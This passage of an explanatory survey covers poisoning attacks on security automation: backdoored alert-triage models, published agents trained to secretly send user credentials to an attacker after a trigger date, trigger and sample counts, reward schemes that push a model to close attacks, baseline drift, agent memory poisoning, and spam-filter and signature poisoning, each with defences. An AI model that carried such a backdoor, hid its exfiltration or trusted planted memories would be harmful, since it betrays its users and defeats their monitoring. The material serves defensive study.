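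Fine-tuning a small model takes little data or computing time. In *OpenSOC-AI*, Garware and Zisad (2026) trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 450 labelled log entries in under five minutes on one graphics card. It identified the correct threat type for 68% of 50 test entries, which they note is too inaccurate for unsupervised use. They published the dataset and the adapter, a small file of changes that turns the original model into the fine-tuned one. Publishing these files helps companies that can't afford a security team, but an attacker can publish a poisoned dataset or adapter just as easily.

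### How a poisoned model reaches the team

An attacker who publishes a finished model controls both the training examples and the training, and can test the backdoor before release, whereas one who poisons a shared dataset controls only some of the examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) acted as the publisher and fine-tuned open-weight models as software-engineering agents that worked normally until the system date reached a chosen year. After that, the agents also sent the user's credentials to the attacker on at least 99.6% of requests, and at standard settings their replies never mentioned it. The poisoned versions of the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged within 0.6 points of the original on 18 benchmarks, so someone choosing a model by those scores would have had no reason to reject them.

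Known malicious uploads to public hubs have carried harmful code rather than models trained to give biased verdicts. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a November scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site found five with ordinary malware hidden in the model files. They had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The July break-in also started with an upload, a dataset that ran code on the servers processing it, but Help Net Security reports that the company had found no tampering with public models. Neither case shows how many shared models give biased verdicts, because such models contain no malware to find. Model signing wouldn't reveal them either, since a signature only confirms who published the file and that it hasn't changed since.

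### One user's alerts

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) tests a model fine-tuned to give biased verdicts. In its scenario, a team that protects critical infrastructure runs an open-weight model on its own premises to sort alerts. About 90% of these alerts need no investigation. The team switches to a fine-tuned version of the same model because it has a better benchmark score, but whoever made that version trained it to dismiss every alert from one user, "Alice".

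The clean dataset had 1,000 synthetic alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each consisted of a user name, a short text about a suspicious process, and a label. Karlsen and Eilertsen then wrote 200 malicious alerts with the user name Alice, all labelled benign. They added 100 of these to the clean dataset and kept the other 100 for testing. They trained two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and restricted each model's output during training to two options, benign or malicious.

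| | Llama: validation accuracy | Llama: Alice's attacks dismissed | Qwen: validation accuracy | Qwen: Alice's attacks dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Tuned on clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice, yet both looked far better than the untuned models the team would compare them with. The Qwen model tuned on clean data dismissed 71% of those alerts, so poisoning added only 29 percentage points for Qwen, compared with 80 for Llama. A team that had fine-tuned Llama on clean data itself would have noticed that the downloaded model was 13 points less accurate than its own.

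The poisoned models' accuracy is unimpressive because 85% of the clean alerts were benign. A program that dismissed every alert would score about 85% on a validation set with the same mix, slightly more than either poisoned model. The untuned models scored close to the 15% that a program would get by calling every alert malicious. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many attacks by other users the poisoned models dismissed, so the poison may have taught the models to dismiss alerts in general, not just Alice's. An identity-swap test, which repeats the same alerts under other names, would distinguish the two.

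They also acknowledge that the data was simplified. All the alerts had the same structure, while real ones combine many fields and formats with a lot of irrelevant detail. The experiment is good evidence that a modest number of wrong labels can make a small model dismiss a particular group of attacks, but much weaker evidence that the backdoor would stay hidden in a working SOC.

### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

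The 100 poisoned alerts made up 9% of the combined dataset. An attacker is unlikely to control 9% of a collection as large as CrowdStrike's, so it matters whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned examples or on their number.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. The study covered pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

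Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random fragments of words. The models learned to produce gibberish whenever they met the trigger. This is easy to learn because the output doesn't depend on the text before the trigger. A triage backdoor has to produce a valid verdict, often with a plausible explanation, when the trigger is only one of many fields in an alert. Souly and colleagues also tested the models before the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They leave open whether the backdoors would survive that training and whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. A triage backdoor may therefore need more than 250 poisoned documents.

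Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to triage. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Work from 2026 suggests that attackers do need more poisoned examples to teach a model more complex behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed a backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data again didn't predict the result, but clean data helped the attacker hide the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most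 of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger.

The difference was greater in pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an agent download and run an attacker's program, then put the model through three stages of clean training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish attack, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run. A prompt counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded. A triage model usually judges an alert once, so its failure rate would be lower.

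Hu and colleagues got a much stronger effect from a naturally occurring trigger, which was any file path containing a certain company's name. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model ran the program on 92.7% of prompts, by the same generous count, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. Like the file path, a user or machine name in an alert appears without any effort by the attacker. However, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents, and the researchers didn't test the natural trigger with fewer poisoned documents.

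More selective triggers also require more samples. An attacker might want the backdoor to work only when a certain user, program and server appear together, so that nobody sets it off by accident. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the number of samples needed grew with the number of strings that had to appear together. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 samples.

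Dismissing one user's alerts is probably a simpler behavior than stealing credentials or running a program, at least for a model that outputs only a verdict. The 100 examples that Karlsen and Eilertsen used are therefore a plausible number for their setting. The number needed for a model that reads full alerts and explains its reasoning is unknown, because none of these experiments used real alerts.

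### Removing or finding the backdoor

A team that downloads a model may fine-tune it again on its own clean alerts, which weakens a backdoor but may not remove it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in one model and 49% in a smaller one. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, left the rate at 44% and 55%.

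If a model's weights are open, the buyer can inspect them for signs of a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters and ranks words by how likely they are to be the trigger. The test ranked the correct word first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tried on two families of models. Such a trigger could be a user name. But an attacker who knows about the test can train the model to pass it without weakening the backdoor.

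Monitoring a model's actions is less useful for triage than for other agents. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether the user's request justifies each action before it runs. It caught every attempt to send out credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions. A poisoned triage model would only close alerts, which is its normal job, so a monitor would have to investigate each alert again to detect a problem.

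### A reward that favours closing alerts

A triage model can also learn to dismiss attacks when nobody has tampered with its data. Canale fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on alerts from the simulated company, first by supervised training on the correct answers and then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model answered each alert eight times, a program scored the answers, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The scores for the verdict were:

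| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (close) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

These numbers look cautious, since closing an attack earns the worst score. But suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack. The average scores are then:

closing: (1 − p) · 1 + p · (−1) = 1 − 2p

reviewing: (1 − p) · 0 + p · 0.5 = 0.5p

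Closing an alert earns more than sending it to review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4. For example, if ten alerts each have a 30% chance of being an attack, closing them all earns 4 points on average but dismisses about three attacks, while sending them all to review earns 1.5. Calling an alert malicious earns 1.5p − 0.5 on average, which is more than review earns when p > 0.5. So review was the best choice only for alerts with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, although uncertain alerts most need a person to check them.

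Canale left ten attack types out of the training data to see how the model handled unfamiliar attacks. Four of the ten types produced a total of 83 alerts that reached triage.

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unseen attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% |
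| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 13.5–33.5% | 43.4–85.5% | 94.3–98.7% |

All six reinforcement-learning runs made the model close more attacks, both familiar and unseen. A second supervised pass made it close fewer attacks, and it still closed almost as many false alarms as after the first pass. However, 56 of the 83 unseen alerts were of one type, the use of emergency access when there was no emergency, so the exact percentages depend heavily on how the model treated that type.

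The reward would explain this result if the model gave unfamiliar attacks a low probability, but Canale presents that only as a hypothesis. The model's estimate of *p* is unknown because it reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 should have helped, since closing an alert would then be worthwhile only if *p* was below about 0.15. The share of unseen attacks that the model closed fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 67% to 70% in another.

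Part of the reason may be that the training method rescales the scores within each group of eight answers. If one answer closes an attack and seven send it to review, the closure gets a rescaled score of −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 5. The larger penalty therefore changed the training less than its size suggests. Each run also relied on few updates, because all the answers scored the same in at least 281 of the 320 groups, which gave the model nothing to learn from. In a separate run with every attack type in the training data, reinforcement learning reduced the share of attack alerts closed from 27% to 16%.

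The constant confidence was also a problem because it always met the threshold for closing an alert in Canale's recommended policy. The models learned it from the supervised examples, which all gave a confidence of 0.9. In the complete pipeline, 25 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict. The model trained with one supervised pass left 15 of them without an alert, while the one trained with two passes missed none. Canale suggests calculating confidence outside the model's text, but didn't test this.

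Khanna and colleagues similarly used a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, which by the same arithmetic favours closing whenever *p* is below 0.5. They used a calibrator, a second model trained to estimate whether the first was right, to decide when to trust a verdict. They set its threshold so that 98% of the detections it allowed the system to close would be benign. In the test week, only 90.8% were benign, so about one in eleven closed detections was malicious.

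A calibrator wouldn't protect much against poisoned labels, because it learns from the same labels as the triage model. If those labels mark one user's attacks as benign, the calibrator will learn that dismissing them is correct.

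## Corrupted baselines, exceptions and agent memory

Security agents keep learning after their developers finish training them. They update baselines, collect exceptions and reuse analysts' verdicts as labels, and those built on language models may also keep notes on past cases. An attacker inside the victim's network can influence all of this without access to a vendor's training set, though doing so often takes patience.

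### Moving a baseline step by step

Normal activity changes as people change jobs and companies install new software, so a baseline has to change too. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how fast an attacker can exploit these updates in a very simple detector. The detector represents each event as a point and averages *n* past points to get a centre. It accepts any new point within a distance *r* of the centre and raises an alarm for the rest. Only accepted points enter the average. The attacker can add points but cannot alter or delete anyone else's.

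Suppose the planned attack lies four radii from the centre. The attacker first sends harmless events that fall just inside the accepted region, on the side nearest the attack. Each one pulls the centre slightly towards the attack, so the next can lie slightly further out. Once the centre has moved three radii, the detector accepts the attack itself.

The number of events this takes depends on the detector's memory. With a fixed window, every new point has a weight of 1/*n*, so it moves the centre by at most *r*/*n*. Moving the centre a distance *D* therefore takes

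i = nD/r

points. If the detector never forgets, the weights shrink as points accumulate, from 1/(n+1) to 1/(n+2) and so on. The total movement after *i* points is then

r · [1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i)] ≈ r · ln(1 + i/n)

and setting this equal to *D* gives

i ≈ n(e^(D/r) − 1)

For a detector that starts with 1,000 points and has a radius of 1, the two formulas give:

| Distance to move the centre | Points needed, fixed window | Points needed, ever-growing memory |
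|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 180 | about 197 |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 1,718 |
| 2 | 2,000 | about 6,389 |
| 3 | 3,000 | about 19,086 |

The long memory in the last row slows attackers, but the same formulas apply to legitimate change. If the company's own activity drifts by three radii, the detector with growing memory also needs at least 19,000 points to follow it, and it raises false alarms until it catches up. After a year of operation, it would hardly adapt at all. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed window as a compromise. Doubling the window doubles both the attacker's work and the time the detector needs to learn a real change.

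The first row matters more in practice. Kloft and Laskov measured how far 20 classes of web attack lay outside the boundary of a detector trained on real web requests, and the distances ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 radii. At these distances, the two kinds of memory offer nearly the same protection. In a separate test with a window of 250 requests, the number of points the attacker had to send never exceeded 35% of the window size.

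The radius stays fixed in this analysis. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain that operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and that attackers could also poison the radius if the detector learned it. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes a weakness of this kind in a shared baseline of which programs start which others. One participating computer can report many rare program launches unrelated to the planned attack. These fill the rare end of the scale and lower the thresholds for every category of anomaly, so the attack's launches may no longer stand out.

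### How much of the traffic the attacker supplies

The table assumes that only the attacker sends events. Normally other people's activity pulls the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the traffic, the average push per event is νr/n and the average pull back is (1 − ν)D/n. The centre stops moving when these are equal, at

D = r · ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by only about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it three radii would take 75% of the traffic. The web attacks were much closer, and by this formula they needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. When Kloft and Laskov checked the highest figure by simulation, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

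This limit holds only while the detector keeps accepting the harmless events that pull the centre back. As the centre moves, some harmless events fall outside the boundary and become false alarms. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommend that the detector stop learning and return to a safe earlier state when its false-alarm rate passes a threshold, which was 0.5% in their tests. To estimate the rate reliably, the detector can hold new data for, say, 24 hours before learning from it. The experiments measured false alarms on requests known to be harmless. A SOC would need a similar trusted set, or analysts to recognise the false alarms.

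A busy public website may be safe, because few attackers could send 15% of its requests. Baselines for individual accounts, like those in Canale's simulation, are probably much easier to shift. An intruder who takes over a rarely used service account may produce nearly all of its activity, leaving almost no legitimate activity to correct the baseline. Comparing the account with similar accounts would help, since the intruder doesn't control those.

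### ANTIDOTE and the robust alternative

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, poisoned a detector that was closer to real use. It monitored traffic on Abilene, a research network linking 12 sites in the United States, for the sudden surges caused by denial-of-service attacks. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the four main patterns of variation in the traffic. It treated traffic that followed these patterns as normal and raised an alarm when too much of the traffic did not fit them.

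Because PCA models the variation in its training traffic, an attacker can add junk traffic of uneven volume along the route of the planned attack. If the route varies enough during training, PCA treats surges there as part of the normal pattern. The detector missed 3.67% of attacks before poisoning. It missed 28% after an attacker who could see only the local traffic spent a week increasing the average volume on the affected links by 10%. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could raise this to 38%, but nobody is likely to have that knowledge.

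Poisoning over several weeks needed smaller increases in traffic. The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever it had flagged. When the attacker increased the traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed half the attacks after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. At the slower rates, it rejected only about 5% of the junk traffic, so its filtering gave little protection. Rubinstein and colleagues ran the multi-week tests on artificial traffic, because the real traffic changed so much between weeks that PCA didn't work consistently even without an attacker.

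Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces the usual measure of variation with one that a few extreme values can't distort. PCA maximises the standard deviation. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation:

MAD = median of |x − median(x)|

For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation is about 1.6 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. If an attacker changes the 5 to 500, the standard deviation rises to about 222, while the MAD stays at 1. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alarm threshold.

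Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports that PCA and ANTIDOTE performed about equally well on clean data. With 10% junk traffic, PCA became much worse at separating attacks from normal traffic and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. At 20%, PCA was close to guessing. An earlier abstract by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, had already ruled out the simpler fix of giving PCA more components.

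Medians fail once the attacker controls half the data, so ANTIDOTE would suit a network that many people share better than the baseline of one compromised account. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates the minimum number of poisoned samples for three other common types of detector.

### Signals that count for less when they are frequent

An attacker can also reduce an alarm's importance without changing the baseline. Under Canale's weighting formula, w = s/(1 + f/10), a rule that fires 90 times a day keeps a tenth of its weight.

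Suppose a rule has a score of 0.9 and normally fires twice a day. Its weight is 0.75, enough to raise an alert on its own. At 90 firings a day, the weight falls to 0.09, and it would take 13 such signals to push the risk past the threshold of 0.7. They would have to come in quick succession because the risk in Canale's pipeline halves every six hours.

This explains why recall on new malicious programs fell to 5% when the simulated company was installing 300 harmless ones a day. If the rule for new programs fired once for each of them, it would keep only 1/31 of its weight. The test had no attacker, but it is a fairly safe inference that an intruder could get the same result by deliberately installing harmless programs, because the formula doesn't depend on why a rule fires. The harder part would be installing hundreds of programs without anyone asking why.

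A gentler discount would be harder to exploit. Canale also tried w = s/(1 + log(1 + f)), which with natural logarithms leaves a rule 18% of its weight at 90 firings a day and 15% at 300. But it produced 290 false positives a day, compared with 30 under the strong discount, and found 10% of attacks within the alert budget instead of 49%. A defender could instead keep the strong discount and limit how much any one machine or account can add to *f*, so that one noisy laptop would do less to weaken a rule for the whole company. Canale didn't test such a limit.

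### Exceptions earned by nuisance alerts

Discounting reduces a rule's weight gradually, while an exception immediately stops the rule from applying to a particular machine or account. An intruder can trigger a rule harmlessly every day until analysts add an exception, then use the same account and the same kind of activity for the real attack. The exception remains in place after the harmless activity stops, whereas a baseline would gradually return to normal.

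Software that learns exceptions during a warm-up period, as Canale's tuned version does, can make the same mistake without an analyst. In a simulation, the software can identify harmless activity with certainty, but on a real network it could learn to ignore an intruder who is already active during the warm-up.

No large SOC could do without exceptions. In Canale's simulation, tuning cut one set of rules' false positives from 4,310 a day to 62, while overall recall fell only from 69% to 60%. Within the alert budget, the tuned rules found 52% of attacks and the untuned rules found none. But the tuned system lost two thirds of its recall on attack types that Canale wrote after the tuning, even though no attacker had tried to shape the exceptions.

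How much an exception helps an intruder therefore depends on its scope. An exception for a single program on a single server gives an intruder few ways to avoid detection, but silencing a rule for every administrator would hide many attacks unrelated to the alerts the exception was meant to stop.

### Verdicts that become labels

When an analyst closes an alert, the verdict often becomes a label for the next round of training. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulated feedback and tampered telemetry among the ways to poison a running system. It also lists feedback loops, which can cause drift without an attacker. An intruder might submit false feedback through a stolen analyst account, or persuade an analyst to close the alert in good faith. Either way, the resulting training data looks like a trusted employee's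 work.

The damage grows if the system also treats its own closures as labels. Take one type of attack, and suppose the model closes 30% of its alerts and sends the rest to analysts, who wrongly close a tenth of those. The share labelled benign is then

0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.37

If retraining makes the model close alerts in proportion to these labels, it closes 37% in the next round. Analysts then see fewer of the attacks, and the share the model closes rises again, to 43%. After twelve rounds the model closes 80%, though the analysts are no less accurate than at the start. If an intruder's cover stories raise the analysts' error rate to 30%, the model passes 80% after only four rounds.

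Real training is less regular, but the error goes in the same direction whenever nobody checks the closed alerts. The simplest remedy is to train only on alerts that a person has reviewed. In the example, the share of attacks labelled benign would then stay at 10%, the analysts' own error rate. Analysts should also review a random sample of the alerts the model closes, because otherwise the training data will contain few examples of the attacks it misses. Neither measure helps much if the reviewer sees the model's verdict first and simply agrees with it.

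### How a false approval enters memory

A language-model agent can learn a false fact from a single case. Many such agents keep memory as short notes. When a case ends, the agent or a second model writes down what seems useful. When a new case arrives, the memory system finds the notes closest in meaning to it and adds them to the model's input. Agents use much the same technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, to search policy documents and old tickets, so a false document can have the same effect as a false memory.

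Suppose an intruder controls the employee's account in the earlier example of a late-evening request from an unknown laptop. Three weeks before the request, the same laptop caused a minor alert. When the agent asked the employee about it, the intruder answered that the IT department had lent out the laptop during a repair. The agent closed the case and noted that the laptop was an approved loan device. When the request for the live servers arrives, the memory system finds this note because it names the same laptop and employee. The note looks like a record of the organisation's own decision, so the agent closes the alert.

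The intruder's claim became more credible when the agent wrote it down without recording who had made it. The claim was one person's unverified answer in the first case, but by the second case the model could not tell it from a fact that the IT department had confirmed. Nothing in the note looks like an instruction or an attack.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) separately measures the share of attempts that get a false entry into memory and the share of those entries that later change the agent's behaviour. The attacker needs both steps to succeed, so if 90% of attempts reach memory and half of the stored entries have an effect, the attack works 45% of the time. Measuring the steps separately also helps defenders decide where to act, because an agent that stores nearly everything can still be safe if it treats retrieved entries as untrusted.

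### What tests of memory poisoning have found

AgentPoison (2024), an early demonstration, planted records in an agent's memory or knowledge base that the agent would retrieve when a trigger appeared in a later task. The attack left the model unchanged, so inspecting its weights would have revealed nothing. The attacker needed a way to write to the store, whereas a later attack, MINJA, needed only ordinary conversations with the agent. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the original MINJA study reported getting entries into memory in over 95% of attempts and producing the wrong output in over 70% on most datasets. But the tests used mostly idealised conditions.

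Commercial assistants are also vulnerable. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) planted a false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each of ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In tests that combined every stage of the attack, success depended heavily on how closely the later request was related to the memory. For closely related requests, the attack changed the model's behaviour in 41% to 74% of cases and led to the attacker's chosen action in 3% to 66%, depending on the model. For distant requests, neither figure exceeded 5%. This puts security agents at risk because an attacker can make the memory closely related to a later alert by naming the same account or laptop in a false approval.

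In *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark that tested ten agents, poisoned memory entries did more damage when they arrived through tools or other agents than when they came from users. All ten agents answered at least 91% of questions correctly with clean memory, but poisoned memory moved between 55% and 67% of their responses towards the attacker's target. A security agent gets most of its information from tools, including log searches and ticket systems, so it relies heavily on one of the more damaging sources.

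Storing information selectively doesn't solve the problem by itself. An unrelated attack, also named *MemPoison* (2026), targeted systems that extract only the important facts from a conversation, and reached success rates of up to 95%. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compared five memory systems and found that their design still makes a difference. Mem0 stored the poison in only 61% of attempts, possibly because some details are lost when a language model summarises each session. The systems differed even more in how often they retrieved the poison later. Poison that arrived halfway through a series of tasks generally had less effect than poison planted at the start, but it still worked.

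The agents in these benchmarks did general tasks rather than alert triage, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a SOC's agent would fail. A security agent may have stricter instructions about what to trust, but it also reads material from attackers every day, which an office assistant usually doesn't.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, graded the public evidence on hidden malicious rules in agents, from laboratory demonstrations to confirmed incidents. Experiments had shown that memory can carry such a rule, but Matsuoka found no public report, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that went all the way from planting a dormant rule to coordinated destruction across many agents. A false approval that hides one intruder is a much simpler attack and would be harder to notice, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it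 hasn't happened.

### Expiry, review and quarantine

Scanning memory for suspicious text can miss a false approval, because it can read exactly like a real one. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* notes that moderation models and memory sanitisation failed against the MINJA attack, whose entries contained plausible reasoning and looked harmless in context. It is more useful to limit how long an entry lasts and what an agent may do based on it.

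An expiry date limits how long an attacker can use a false entry. If the note about the loaned laptop had expired after seven days, the agent would have had to ask again three weeks later. When an exception expires, the rule starts firing again and somebody has to decide whether to silence it. The intruder can repeat the nuisance activity, though, and a busy analyst may renew the exception out of habit. A review should therefore show everything the exception has suppressed since the last renewal, and someone other than the exception's author should approve renewing it. These recommendations are based more on how the attacks work than on measurements, and the right expiry period will depend on how often legitimate circumstances change.

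Quarantine means holding new information back until it is confirmed. For baselines, a day's delay is useful in itself, because it gives the detector enough data to detect a rise in false alarms. A false approval in an agent's memory looks just as convincing after a day, so it needs to be checked against a source the attacker doesn't control. In the laptop example, the agent could look for the loan in the IT department's device inventory. Until it finds a matching record, it could keep the note as an unconfirmed statement by the employee, and a deterministic policy could prevent it from closing an alert on that basis. This takes some analyst time, since real approvals are often informal and never recorded in an inventory.

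Zhang and colleagues recommend logging the source, author and age of every document an agent retrieves, and checking each document for unexpected changes. They also suggest looking for documents that keep appearing in unrelated sessions, which can be a sign that someone designed them to be retrieved. A false approval aimed at one laptop would pass that last test, because the agent would retrieve it only in sessions involving that laptop.

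Cleanup has to continue after the false entry is found. Matsuoka points out that replacing a model leaves poisoned memory in place, and that restoring a system from backup can bring the poison back. By then the agent may also have used the false approval to close other alerts. Deleting the entry doesn't correct those verdicts or any labels, exceptions or new memories made from them.

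## False alarms from planted samples, shared intelligence and alert flooding

Corrupted data can also make harmless activity look like an attack. If a detector raises enough false alarms, its users may turn it off. A company could profit if antivirus products treated a competitor's software as malware. An intruder benefits when analysts spend the day on harmless alerts and never reach the real attack.

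Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, distinguish availability attacks, which cause false positives, from integrity attacks, which cause false negatives. An availability attack can be indiscriminate or have a narrow target. In their example of a narrow attack, a contractor wants a customer's spam filter to discard competing bids.

### A spam filter trained against ordinary mail

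Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter downloaded over 700,000 times. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's incoming mail, and that the attacker's emails are all labelled "spam". Those labels are correct, so this is clean-label poisoning, but it aims to cause false positives rather than plant a backdoor.

The filter gives each word *w* a score between 0 and 1, and a high score suggests spam:

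score(w) = L·s(w) / [L·s(w) + S·l(w)]

*L* and *S* are the numbers of legitimate and spam emails in the training set, and l(w) and s(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. In a dictionary attack, every email the attacker sends contains a huge list of words. Suppose the training set has 5,000 emails of each kind and the attacker adds 101 emails that contain all the words below:

| Word | Legitimate emails with it | Spam emails with it | Score before | Score after |
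|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2,500 | 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Less common | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Rare | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The attack barely changes the scores of common words but badly distorts those of rare ones, such as the names of colleagues and projects, which normally help the filter recognise legitimate mail. The real filter also pulls the scores of words it has seldom seen towards a neutral value. It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. By default, it treats messages scoring above 0.9 as spam, those scoring 0.15 or less as legitimate, and the rest as "unsure".

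In a test with 10,000 emails, half of them spam, the attacker filled emails with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. Poisoning 1% of the training set made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. However, the attacker had to send more text than the 1% figure suggests. At a poison rate of 2%, the attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so anyone who checked their length would have noticed them.

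The focused attack needs fewer words because it targets one email that the attacker expects. With 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of each target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. This is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 target emails.

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first trains small filters with and without each new email, and rejects the email if including it makes too many legitimate messages look like spam. In a small test, it caught every dictionary email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't recognise the focused attack, because the email the attacker wanted to block hadn't arrived yet and wasn't in the test data. Similarly, a SOC that tests each detector update on last month's harmless activity would miss poisoned samples that make the detector flag software the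 SOC will install next month.

The second defence adjusts the two thresholds after each round of training. The filter then never classed legitimate mail as spam, but with 1% poison it labelled nearly all the real spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

Modern malware detectors can learn false alarms, just as older, simpler filters like SpamBayes can. The flipped-label attack by Yang, Wang and colleagues showed this with its harmless targets.

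### Signatures written from the attacker's samples

In the mid-2000s, researchers built systems that wrote signatures automatically, because worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread faster than analysts could respond. These systems collected suspicious traffic, looked for byte strings that the samples shared, and blocked other traffic that contained them. The attacker supplied the samples, so they could influence what the systems blocked.

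*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed how an attacker could make a signature generator harm the network it protects. Nelson and colleagues describe how the attack worked on a generator called Autograph. The attacker's machine first behaves suspiciously enough for Autograph to start collecting its traffic, then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests. Autograph generates signatures from these samples and blocks the legitimate requests.

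A defender can test each new signature on a stored collection of normal traffic and discard it if it matches. Chung and Mok's *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007) describes two versions of the attack that this check doesn't stop if the normal traffic has certain common characteristics. The check is also weaker when the collection is old, because it may lack content that is common today.

Keeping harmless samples out of the suspicious collection isn't enough either. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, attacked a generator called Polygraph using only real worm samples with correct labels. Most of their attacks made Polygraph miss the worm, but one, the correlated outlier attack, can force it to block legitimate traffic. One version of Polygraph gives each request a score by multiplying a ratio for every suspicious string it contains:

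ratio = share of worm samples with the string / share of legitimate requests with the string

For example, suppose the worm can't work without a piece of code that also appears in one legitimate request in 10,000. All worm samples contain it, so its ratio is 10,000. The attacker then picks ten harmless strings that always occur together in one kind of request, which makes up 5% of legitimate traffic, and puts a random three of them in each copy of the worm. Each string now appears in 30% of worm samples and 5% of legitimate requests, for a ratio of 6. The scores are:

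worm: 10,000 × 6³ ≈ 2.2 million

legitimate request with all ten strings: 6¹⁰ ≈ 60 million

Polygraph sets its threshold according to how many false positives its operator allows, but any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks 5% of legitimate traffic. If the operator allows 1%, Polygraph misses every copy of the worm, and if the operator allows more than 5%, it blocks those legitimate requests. The attacker gains either way and can choose which kind of request to put at risk.

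The attack works because Polygraph treats the ten strings as ten independent pieces of evidence, when together they identify only one kind of request. Newsome and colleagues suggest examining what each string does in the attack instead of treating a sample as a bag of bytes. In the example, that would leave only the code the worm needs. A language-model agent that writes detection rules from captured attacks also depends on attacker-made samples, but it may be better able to do this analysis.

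### The antivirus sample-sharing dispute

Antivirus companies exchange malware samples and verdicts because no single company sees all malware. Many of these exchanges go through VirusTotal, which shares its scan results with security companies, so a false verdict by one company can spread to others.

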